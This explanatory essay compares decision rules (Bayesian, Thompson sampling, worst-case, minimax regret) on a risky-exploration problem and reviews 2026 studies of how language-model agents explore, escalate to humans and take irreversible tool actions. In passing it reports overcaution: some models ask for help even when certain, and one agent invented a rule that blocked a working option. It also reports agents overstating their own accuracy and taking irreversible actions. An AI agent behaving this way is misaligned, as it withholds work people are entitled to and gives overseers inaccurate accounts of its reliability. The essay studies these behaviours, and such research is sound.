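Endless testing is as dangerous here as it is for asymptotically optimal agents. Suppose the robot that passes a staircase every day has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5, and a false hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for driving down the stairs. This prediction is always higher than the robot's long-run average reward, so the robot must test it.

The allowances determine how soon this happens. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest one scheme in which the hypothesis in position i on the list receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. If the safe action's hypothesis bids 0.5 and nothing else bids more, the staircase hypothesis wins once it has saved more than 0.5. This takes about 50 rounds if it is third on the list, 150,000 if it is fifth, and 3 × 10²¹ if it is tenth. A designer who knew which hypotheses were dangerous could put them far down the list or leave them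 out, but without that knowledge might put a dangerous one in third place.

The theory also ignores how a choice affects later rounds, since Oesterheld and colleagues require only that the agent learn to get the highest reward in the current round. If driving down the staircase earned the robot a reward of 1 but wrecked it, leaving it with 0 in every later round, the hypothesis's promised reward would still be correct for the round in which the robot was wrecked.

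## The same choice under each rule

The rules described so far are easiest to compare on a single problem. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds left and a known action that yields a reward of 0.5 per round. As in the earlier example, it also has an untried action that may be good (0.9 per round), poor (0.2 per round), or a trap, after which every round yields 0. Trying the action once reveals which of the three it is.

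The known action earns 50 over the 100 rounds. If the agent tries the new action at once and then keeps the better one, it earns 40 more than this if the new action is good, 0.3 less if it is poor, and 50 less if it is a trap. Let the probability of the good case be 0.1 and that of the trap q. The expected gain from trying is then

0.1 × 40 − (0.9 − q) × 0.3 − q × 50.

This is about 3.2 if q is 0.01 and about −1.2 if q is 0.10, so a Bayesian should try the action if she thinks q is below about 0.075. That threshold is slightly lower than 0.08, the value at which no horizon is long enough.

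A greedy agent never tries it, because its expected payoff in the current round is at most 0.27.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling and redraws its hypothesis every round has a 10% chance of trying the action each time. Over 100 rounds, it has a 99.997% chance of trying the action at least once, on average first doing so in round 10. These figures don't depend on q. Even if every bad case were a trap, the agent would still try the action and would lose an average of 37 of its 50 units. If it drew a hypothesis only once for all 100 rounds, its chance of ever trying the action would be 10%.

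A worst-case agent that puts no upper limit on the probability of a trap refuses to try the action, and forgoes 0.4 a round if the action was good. If it had grounds to cap that probability at 0.05, it would try the action.

An agent with a mentor asks her what to do. If she knows what the unfamiliar action does, the agent gains 40 in the good case and loses nothing in the others. If she knows only the familiar action, the agent earns 50.

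### Minimax regret

Savage proposed another rule in 1951. The agent compares each policy with the best one for each possible world and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes this as aiming to be nearly optimal whatever the true state is, and calls the maxmin rule "intentionally ultra-conservative".

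Suppose the agent tries the new action at once with probability p and otherwise never tries it. Its expected regret per round is 0.4 × (1 − p) in the good world and 0.5 × p in the trap world. Both equal 2/9 when p is 4/9, for a total of about 22 units over the 100 rounds. The poor world hardly matters, because trying the action there loses only 0.3, and only once.

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives the general formula for two actions. If the agent can lose at most L by refusing and at most M by trying, it should try with probability L/(L + M), and its largest expected regret is LM/(L + M). If it could not randomize and had to choose between trying at once and never trying, it would refuse and risk a regret of 0.4. A Bayesian normally has no reason to randomize, because one of her options has the higher expected utility.

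No policy does better than 2/9 in both worlds. The two worlds look the same until the agent tries the action, so its only real decision is when to try. If it tries after a fraction x of the rounds, its regret per round is 0.4x in the good world and 0.5(1 − x) in the trap world. Give the first a weight of 5/9 and the second a weight of 4/9, and the weighted average is

(5/9) × 0.4x + (4/9) × 0.5(1 − x) = 2/9,

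whatever x is. At least one of the two must therefore be 2/9 or more. Choosing x at random doesn't change this average.

The agent can get almost the same guarantee without randomizing by taking the known action for 56 rounds and then trying the new one. Its regret is then 0.224 per round in the good world and 0.22 in the trap world.

The agent may find this plan hard to keep. After 50 rounds, an agent that considers only the remaining 50 will calculate that it should wait for 5/9 of them, about 28 more. It will keep postponing the trial and never make it. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) explains procrastination this way, using the example of a student who always plans to start studying tomorrow. Halpern and Leung prove that if the agent keeps comparing itself with the plans it has already passed up, and learns nothing new, its preferences won't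 reverse. In this case, the agent has to count the 20 units it would already have lost in the good world.

The randomized policy needs a similar commitment, because the agent must draw once and accept the result. If it drew again every round, it would have a 95% chance of trying the action within five rounds, and its expected regret in the trap world would be 0.49 per round.

The table shows how much more or less than 50 each agent earns on average. The last two columns use the true probability of a trap, which may differ from what the agent believes.

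| Agent | Good world | Trap world | True q = 0.01 | True q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, worst-case, or Bayesian who believes q = 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian who believes q = 0.01 | +40 | −50 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Thompson sampling, redrawn every round | +36.4 | −45.5 | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| Minimax regret, one draw | +17.8 | −22.2 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Has a mentor who knows the answer | +40 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

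### Objections to minimax regret

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, study minimax regret as a tool for planning infrastructure such as power stations. They see one clear advantage over the maxmin (worst-case) rule. Suppose action A yields 0.9 in normal years and 0.01 in a flood, while action B yields 0.3 and 0.02. The maxmin rule selects B because it yields 0.01 more in a flood. Minimax regret selects A, whose largest regret is 0.01, compared with 0.6 for B. In simulations with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under the maxmin rule.

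Their main objection is that the planner replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary list of scenarios. If the list gains a scenario in which the new action yields 2 a round, refusing could lose 1.5 a round, and the probability of trying the action rises from 4/9 to 3/4, however far-fetched that scenario is.

The choice can also depend on options the agent rejects. Suppose the agent must pick one action for all 100 rounds without randomizing, and only the good and trap worlds are possible. The known action's largest regret is 0.4 and the new action's is 0.5, so the agent picks the known action. If a third action is added that pays 1.1 in the good world and −0.2 in the trap world, the largest regrets become 0.6 for the known action, 0.5 for the new one and 0.7 for the third. The agent then switches to the new action, even though the third ranks last under the agent's rule. Anderson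 and Zachary warn that companies bidding for public projects could exploit this.

### How far to trust a prior about traps

By the figures in the table, a Bayesian who believes q is 0.10 when it is really 0.01 refuses and misses an expected gain of 3.2, while one who makes the opposite mistake tries and loses 1.2 on average. The risk of a small error in the prior is therefore not a reason for caution, but the risk of a large one is. If the probability of the good case stays at 0.1, refusing never gives up more than 3.7 on average, while trying loses 21 if q is 0.5 and 41 if it is 0.9.

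Evidence matters most here when it rules out a high q. Suppose people have tried 39 comparable actions and none was a trap. If q were 0.075 or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. A Bayesian with a moderate prior would probably try the action, and so would a worst-case agent that accepted 0.075 as a 95% upper limit on q. Manski thinks Bayesian choice can be compelling when the prior has a credible basis, and a record like this would provide one. Without such a record, minimax regret or a worst-case rule at least doesn't depend on an invented figure.

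Comparable actions may be hard to identify. Liaw and Plaut assume a limit on how fast payoffs can change as a situation becomes less familiar. If a familiar case pays 0.5 and the payoff can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, then a case 0.3 away pays at least 0.2 and can't be a disaster. At a distance of 100, the same limit allows a loss of 99.5. They prove that if the average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret.

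A designer who can simulate the dangerous cases has another source of evidence. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the best possible average is close to 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then gets at least 99% of the best possible average. Training for a high average may therefore produce such a mouse, which will fail if the cheese is usually elsewhere after training. Training for minimax regret uses an adversary that looks for the mazes where the mouse does worst, so a mouse that always runs to the corner would be trained on mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

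Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, the policy loses at most ε on average under any mixture of the mazes. In their experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes failed too. The approach is suitable when a simulator contains the relevant traps and gives the right reward for avoiding them, but it doesn't protect against traps missing from the simulator.

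### Whether mistakes can be undone

Suppose someone can repair the damage from a trap after ten rounds, so the agent loses 5 units instead of 50. A Bayesian should then try the new action unless q is above 0.79, and the minimax-regret agent tries it with probability 8/9. The worst-case agent with no limit on q still refuses, because it could end up with 45 units by trying the action and would get 50 by refusing. The greedy agent also refuses, because it considers only the current round. Good evidence that mistakes are reversible would settle most of the disagreement.

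*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully undoing an AI agent's use of a software tool. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A saved copy of a file meets only the first condition. In their experiments, restoring the copy also erased edits someone else had made since.

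People may overestimate how much they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a registry that rates tools by how hard their effects are to reverse. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, he judged 67 too low and six too high. The review wasn't independent, so it is weak evidence about the true error rate, but it suggests that a designer should test a recovery procedure before relying on it.

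Most of what agents do now seems easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify about a million actions that agents took with tools, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four irreversible ones. Claude judged each action separately, so it could have missed harm that builds up over a sequence.

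An action that someone could reverse in principle may be permanent in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that run continuously, found that rolling back mistakes was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing outside effects, such as payments, was rarer still. A designer could reasonably let an agent explore where a tested recovery procedure exists and require more caution elsewhere.

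### Whether help exists

A mentor who knows the answer is worth 4 units to an agent that would otherwise refuse. If q is 0.01, the agent could gain 3.2 by trying the action itself, so the mentor's answer adds only about 0.8. The mentor is therefore most valuable when the danger is serious enough to stop the agent from experimenting.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for when an agent should ask for help. If the penalty is c for asking and w for a mistake, the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/w. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 50 for a mistake, it should ask unless it is at least 98% sure.

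Researchers tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it was equally likely to act or ask. That accuracy ranged from 53% to more than 100%, meaning that some models would usually ask even when certain to be right. Most models also overestimated their accuracy. Training one model to compare the costs explicitly made its decisions almost perfect when the prompt stated how accurate it was likely to be. Without that information, its score fell to about 84%, because it had not learned to judge its own reliability and made up the missing figure.

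Useless questions also take up the mentor's time. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, 45% to 64% of each model's questions were irrelevant to the missing facts.

A designer who wants to rely on a mentor needs evidence that the agent asks at the right moments and that the mentor knows which actions are traps. Having a person nearby isn't enough. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of the actions it studied, but the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, where the person may also be less able to foresee the result.

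### What performance is compared with

People who agree on all the probabilities may still judge the same outcome differently. The table gives the regret of two agents by three standards. One agent falls into the trap in round 1, and the other refuses a good action.

| Compared with | Falls into the trap | Refuses a good action |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy from the start | 50 | 40 |
| The best policy from round 2, given the agent's position | 0 | 39.6 |
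| A mentor who always takes the known action | 50 | 0 |

The second standard, which resembles asymptotic optimality, favours trying everything, and the third favours imitation. The first counts both kinds of mistake, and minimax regret balances them.

How an agent should compare a new action with a known one depends partly on how good the known one is. Manski discusses an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19, in which 19 of 99 patients who received the drugs died, compared with 25 of 100 who received only standard care. The researchers reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski accepts that it may be reasonable to require proof that a new treatment is better when standard care is known to work well, but in early 2020 there was no such standard care for COVID-19. For trials like this, choosing the treatment with the better average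 result is close to the minimax-regret rule, and would have meant choosing the drugs.

If the known action paid 0.85 instead of 0.5, the minimax-regret agent would try the new action with probability 1/18 instead of 4/9. Refusing it could lose only 0.05 a round, while trying it would lose 0.85 if it were a trap.

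## How language-model agents explore

Language models are a practical test of whether broad knowledge can replace exploration. A model trained on text about farms, kitchens and software can often guess what an untried action will do, so it may not need to try it. Experiments from 2026 put models in situations where such guesses were useless or wrong. Many explored too little, although some of the newest did much better.

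### Knowledge that helps or misleads

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) changed only the names of the options a model chose between. In one version, the model repeatedly chooses which of three fields to farm. Each field has a fixed yield (75, 50 or 25), so trying each once is enough to find the best. The names can be helpful, such as "Productive Grassland" for the best field and "Arid Desert" for the worst. They can also be misleading, with those two names swapped, or meaningless strings of characters.

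The table shows regret on a scale where always choosing the worst field scores 1. The baseline is UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average payoff. The bonus is larger for options it has tried less often.

| Agent | Released | Helpful names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2025 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
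| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2026 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 (ignores names) | – | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful names, OLMo did better than UCB1 because it didn't need to explore. With misleading names, it chose the worst field almost every time and rarely tried another, which could have revealed its mistake. Gemini matched UCB1 on most problems. The main exception was a harder task, recommending clothes to suit a user and a climate, where its regret was 0.07 with helpful names and 0.56 with misleading ones. These figures come from only ten runs per condition.

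The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the best option gave −25 instead of 75. This doesn't change which option is best or by how much. The models seem to have judged the rewards against the scores they usually saw in their training text, where a negative number is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Settling too early

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three search problems in which names give no hints. In HillSearch, the model picks points on a hidden curve and learns the height at each. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch, some paths start with high rewards but hardly improve, while others start low and end much higher. In MaxSatSearch, the model chooses 15 yes-or-no settings, and two-thirds of the score depends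 on getting four particular settings right at the same time.

Only the best result counts, so a bad query does no harm beyond using up one query. The baselines are heuristics a few lines long. The HillSearch baseline spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. The MaxSatSearch baseline guesses at random for half its budget. Each guess has a 1/16 chance of getting the four crucial settings right, so at least one of 24 guesses does so about 79% of the time.

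The table shows average scores with a budget of 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible.

| Agent | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Simple heuristic | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The heuristics beat all ten model configurations on all three problems, and larger budgets helped the models much less than they helped the heuristics. In one failed run on HillSearch, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries over the range and placed the other 42 around low hills.

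GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores don't show how well it would do with more. More reasoning didn't reliably help the smaller models. It raised GPT-5 nano's score on HillSearch from 0.31 to 0.48 but lowered GPT-5 mini's from 0.77 to 0.58.

Models also committed early to one option in a far simpler problem. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the model saw both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. They ran Qwen2.5-7B (2024), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) 30 times each. All three models tended to send nearly every question to one peer, and in many runs that peer was B. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm similar to UCB1 mostly chose A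 but kept checking B.

An agent can explore well and still end up with B, because the peers are so similar. Even after 25 questions each, B would have the better record about a fifth of the time. Choosing B throughout also gives only five fewer correct answers on average. The stronger evidence of poor exploration comes from a version in which A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, yet Qwen2.5-7B often sent nearly every question to A.

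### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to make the model's choices more random by raising its temperature, a setting in most models that makes unlikely words more likely. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested temperatures from 0 to 2 on DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, the last two from 2025. They also varied top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely words. In each condition, a model played 200 games of 100 choices between planets X and Y.

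When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, people in an earlier study divided their choices about evenly. At temperature 0, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90–97% of games. This didn't reduce their reward, since the planets were equally good, but it shows how readily early luck led them to keep choosing the same planet.

In another condition, X won 75% of the time and Y 25%, so always choosing X would win about 75 times. At temperature 0, Gemini chose X 98% of the time and won 74 times on average. At temperature 2, it chose X only 65% of the time and won 50 times. It switched planets after about a third of its wins, which is a poor way to look for information. DeepSeek still almost never switched after a loss. Wang and colleagues attribute Gemini's drop in wins to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of its output and could directly explain only about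 two of the lost wins.

Temperature adds randomness without directing it towards what the model doesn't know. If a model gives X a probability of 99% at temperature 1, it will give Y about 9% at temperature 2, whether it has tried Y once or fifty times. UCB's bonus depends on that number. In Choi and colleagues' version, a peer's score after t questions is

success rate + √(ln t / n),

where n is how many questions the peer has had. Suppose that after 20 questions, A has answered 8 of 16 correctly and B 1 of 4. A's score is 0.93 and B's is 1.12, so the next question goes to B.

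The planet experiment has two limits. The models had to answer with a single character, so they couldn't reason first. They also nearly always began with X, which was the better planet whenever the planets differed, so the experiment can't show how often they would have stuck with the worse planet.

### Exploring before there is a task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put models in three text-based worlds, involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. Instead of giving the models a task, they told them to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps. They scored each model by its coverage, the share of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered.

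| Model | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 89.5% |

Training that rewarded the small models for completing tasks in these worlds raised their success rates, from 23.4% to 73.9% for Qwen3-4B. But when told to explore, the trained models discovered less than before. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 7 to 12 steps, compared with 37 to 63 before training. Part of the decline may have come from the models becoming less likely to follow unfamiliar instructions in general, which the experiment doesn't separate from a loss of exploration.

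Claude Opus 4.5 explored well without any special training. To test whether its discoveries were useful, Ye and colleagues gave its notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B before it attempted tasks. The notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from Qwen3-4B's own exploration lowered it by 2.2. Shallow exploration can therefore be worse than none, because it fills the prompt with distracting or incomplete information.

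### Separating the causes

The farm experiment gives the clearest evidence that models rely on associations from their training text, because nothing else changed between conditions. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, describe a similar failure in a simulated science lab. The agent's instructions were to focus on a red light bulb and then turn it on, but the room had no such bulb. The agent kept trying to focus on it instead of looking in other rooms.

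Rewarding models for finishing tasks is a separate cause of limited exploration, which is supported by the fact that coverage fell after training. It can't be the main cause for these small models, though, because they explored little even before that training.

JafariRaviz and colleagues suspect that a long history of queries and results misleads a model into committing to a poor solution. That may be true of their search problems, but it doesn't explain why models committed within the first few rounds of the experiment with two peers, where they saw only a few numbers summarizing each peer's record.

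Models may also try to explore but do it badly. Choi and colleagues tested this by having Qwen2.5-7B choose between two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly chose the worse peer over the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than picking a peer by coin toss. This fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores for the model to act on. So the model would explore when given the scores but couldn't reliably calculate them itself.

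*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then had to name the biased one. Samples carried no reward, so the pursuit of immediate payoffs couldn't distort players' choice of buttons. The best possible strategy succeeds 67.8% of the time. People averaged about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well as they did.

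Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than the human participants. Premature commitment didn't explain every mistake. The best strategy in this game is to keep sampling the most likely button, but GPT-5 without extended reasoning sampled almost regardless of its previous observations. Such an agent would benefit more from choosing its trials better than from varying them more.

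### What helps

Dividing the budget among several independent runs and keeping the best result can improve scores substantially. With four runs of 12 queries instead of one run of 48, GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 to 0.94, and GPT-5 nano's on HillSearch rose from 0.31 to 0.74. However, GPT-5's score on MaxSatSearch fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

An ideal agent would gain nothing from splitting its budget into separate runs, because it could make the same queries in a single run. But splitting can help an agent that commits early, because each run is another chance to commit to something good. Suppose a full run succeeds 20% of the time and a quarter-length run 10%. The probability that at least one of four independent short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. But if a full run always succeeded and a short one succeeded half the time, splitting the budget would lower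 the probability of success from 1 to about 0.94.

Summarizing the history also helped. JafariRaviz and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's transcript with a summary at regular intervals. Its best scores with summaries were 0.62 on HillSearch, up from 0.33, and 0.66 on MaxSatSearch, up from 0.45. The summaries also listed unexplored regions and included a question about whether the model was stuck, so the gains may not have come from the shorter history.

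Summaries can hurt an agent's performance if they replace evidence with conclusions. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly play text games with hidden rules. Kimi K3 averaged 48.0 out of 100 when it kept complete records of earlier games, and 40.4 when it kept only the lessons it had drawn from them. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same either way. In one game, after one combination of ingredients failed, an agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. JafariRaviz and colleagues' summaries avoided this problem by keeping every query and its result.

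Training can reward exploration directly. Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary task training with sessions that rewarded coverage, in a ratio of five to one. Qwen3-4B's success rate was 77.2% after this training, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. It rose to 79.5% when the model could explore before each task. Among failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%. Liu and colleagues had a model write itself tips after each attempt, gave it a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and trained it to act well without the tips. Its performance in the science lab was 128.6% higher than with standard training. In an online shopping task, where existing knowledge is more useful, the gain was 11.3%.

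Letting an algorithm choose is the most dependable remedy in simple problems. When a calculator supplied the scores, Qwen2.5-7B had almost exactly the same regret as UCB. Choi and colleagues also developed a version for groups of models. It estimates how useful each peer will be from features such as the peer's record and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. They tested it on questions where ten agents each held a different passage and only two passages contained the evidence. Agents that picked peers by their own judgment had higher regret than agents that picked at random, while the algorithm did much better than random. Someone still has to define the options and the reward before the algorithm can choose.

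### The newest models

*ExplorationBench* (2026) tests ten leading systems in worlds where prior knowledge is wrong by design. In one world, each system gets a false manual for a small programming language with 31 rules to discover. It runs programs it chooses for four rounds, then must solve 70 new problems without running anything.

No system scored above 15.7% before exploring. After exploring, Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% in the best of its three runs and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 88.1%. Systems that had the same number of turns to think but saw no results from their programs scored at most 11.0%, so broad knowledge and long reasoning did not make up for a lack of trials. Claude Opus 5's best run also slightly exceeded the 85.2% it scored when given all the correct rules at the start.

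The results were much less reliable than the best scores suggest. Claude Opus 5 scored 49.0% in its worst run, and Kimi K3's three runs ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%. When the researchers replayed the experiments from each system's best run, nine of the ten systems scored lower on the replay. They take this as evidence that it matters whether a system chooses its own experiments. But they compared a single replay with the best of three runs, so some of the drop is probably due to luck.

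Li and colleagues also use unfamiliar games. In one, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score of the eleven models, 61.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 56.1. The top human player averaged 53.5 but had a higher peak score than Opus 5.5, 84.3 to 80.1. The strongest players tried more varied strategies, while agents often stopped looking for alternatives once they found something that partly worked.

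Some 2026 models therefore still tend to stop at a partial success. The extreme rigidity in simple bandits may not have persisted. The evidence for it comes from models released by 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite already matched UCB1 on most such problems. Poor coverage was always limited to particular models, as Claude Opus 4.5's results showed.

### Too little exploration or justified caution

An agent that stops exploring early may be making the right choice. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) illustrates this with a prize hidden in one of several boxes. The agent can guess immediately or check a box first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a factor γ. Suppose there are two boxes and one has a 70% chance of holding the prize. Guessing that box is worth 0.7. Checking either box reveals where the prize is, so checking first is worth γ. The agent should therefore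 check if γ is above 0.7 and guess immediately if it is below.

Even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, could follow the best policy when the prompt stated the probabilities. In more realistic tasks, the model has to estimate them. On factual questions, its stated confidence was off by an average of about 62 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced the error to about 3. A model may explore badly because it misjudges what it knows, even if it can weigh the trade-offs correctly.

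Caution can't justify the failures in the search problems, where a bad query only used up part of the budget, or in the worlds without a task. In the bandits, a bad choice lost at most one round's reward. A tester could distinguish rigidity from caution by varying only the harm a mistake would do. A cautious agent should explore more as that harm gets smaller, while a rigid one will behave the same way. Pochampally's models acted less often when an action was irreversible, so at least some models respond to such differences.

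The remedies need the same care. When Austin and colleagues warned models about misleading names and told them to explore, regret usually fell if the names were misleading but rose if they were helpful. In a world with traps, unnecessary exploration could do far more damage. UCB tries every option at least once, and a reward for coverage or novelty rewards an agent for finding a new way to destroy something just as it does for finding a new room. These methods suit choices among options that someone has already found safe enough to try.
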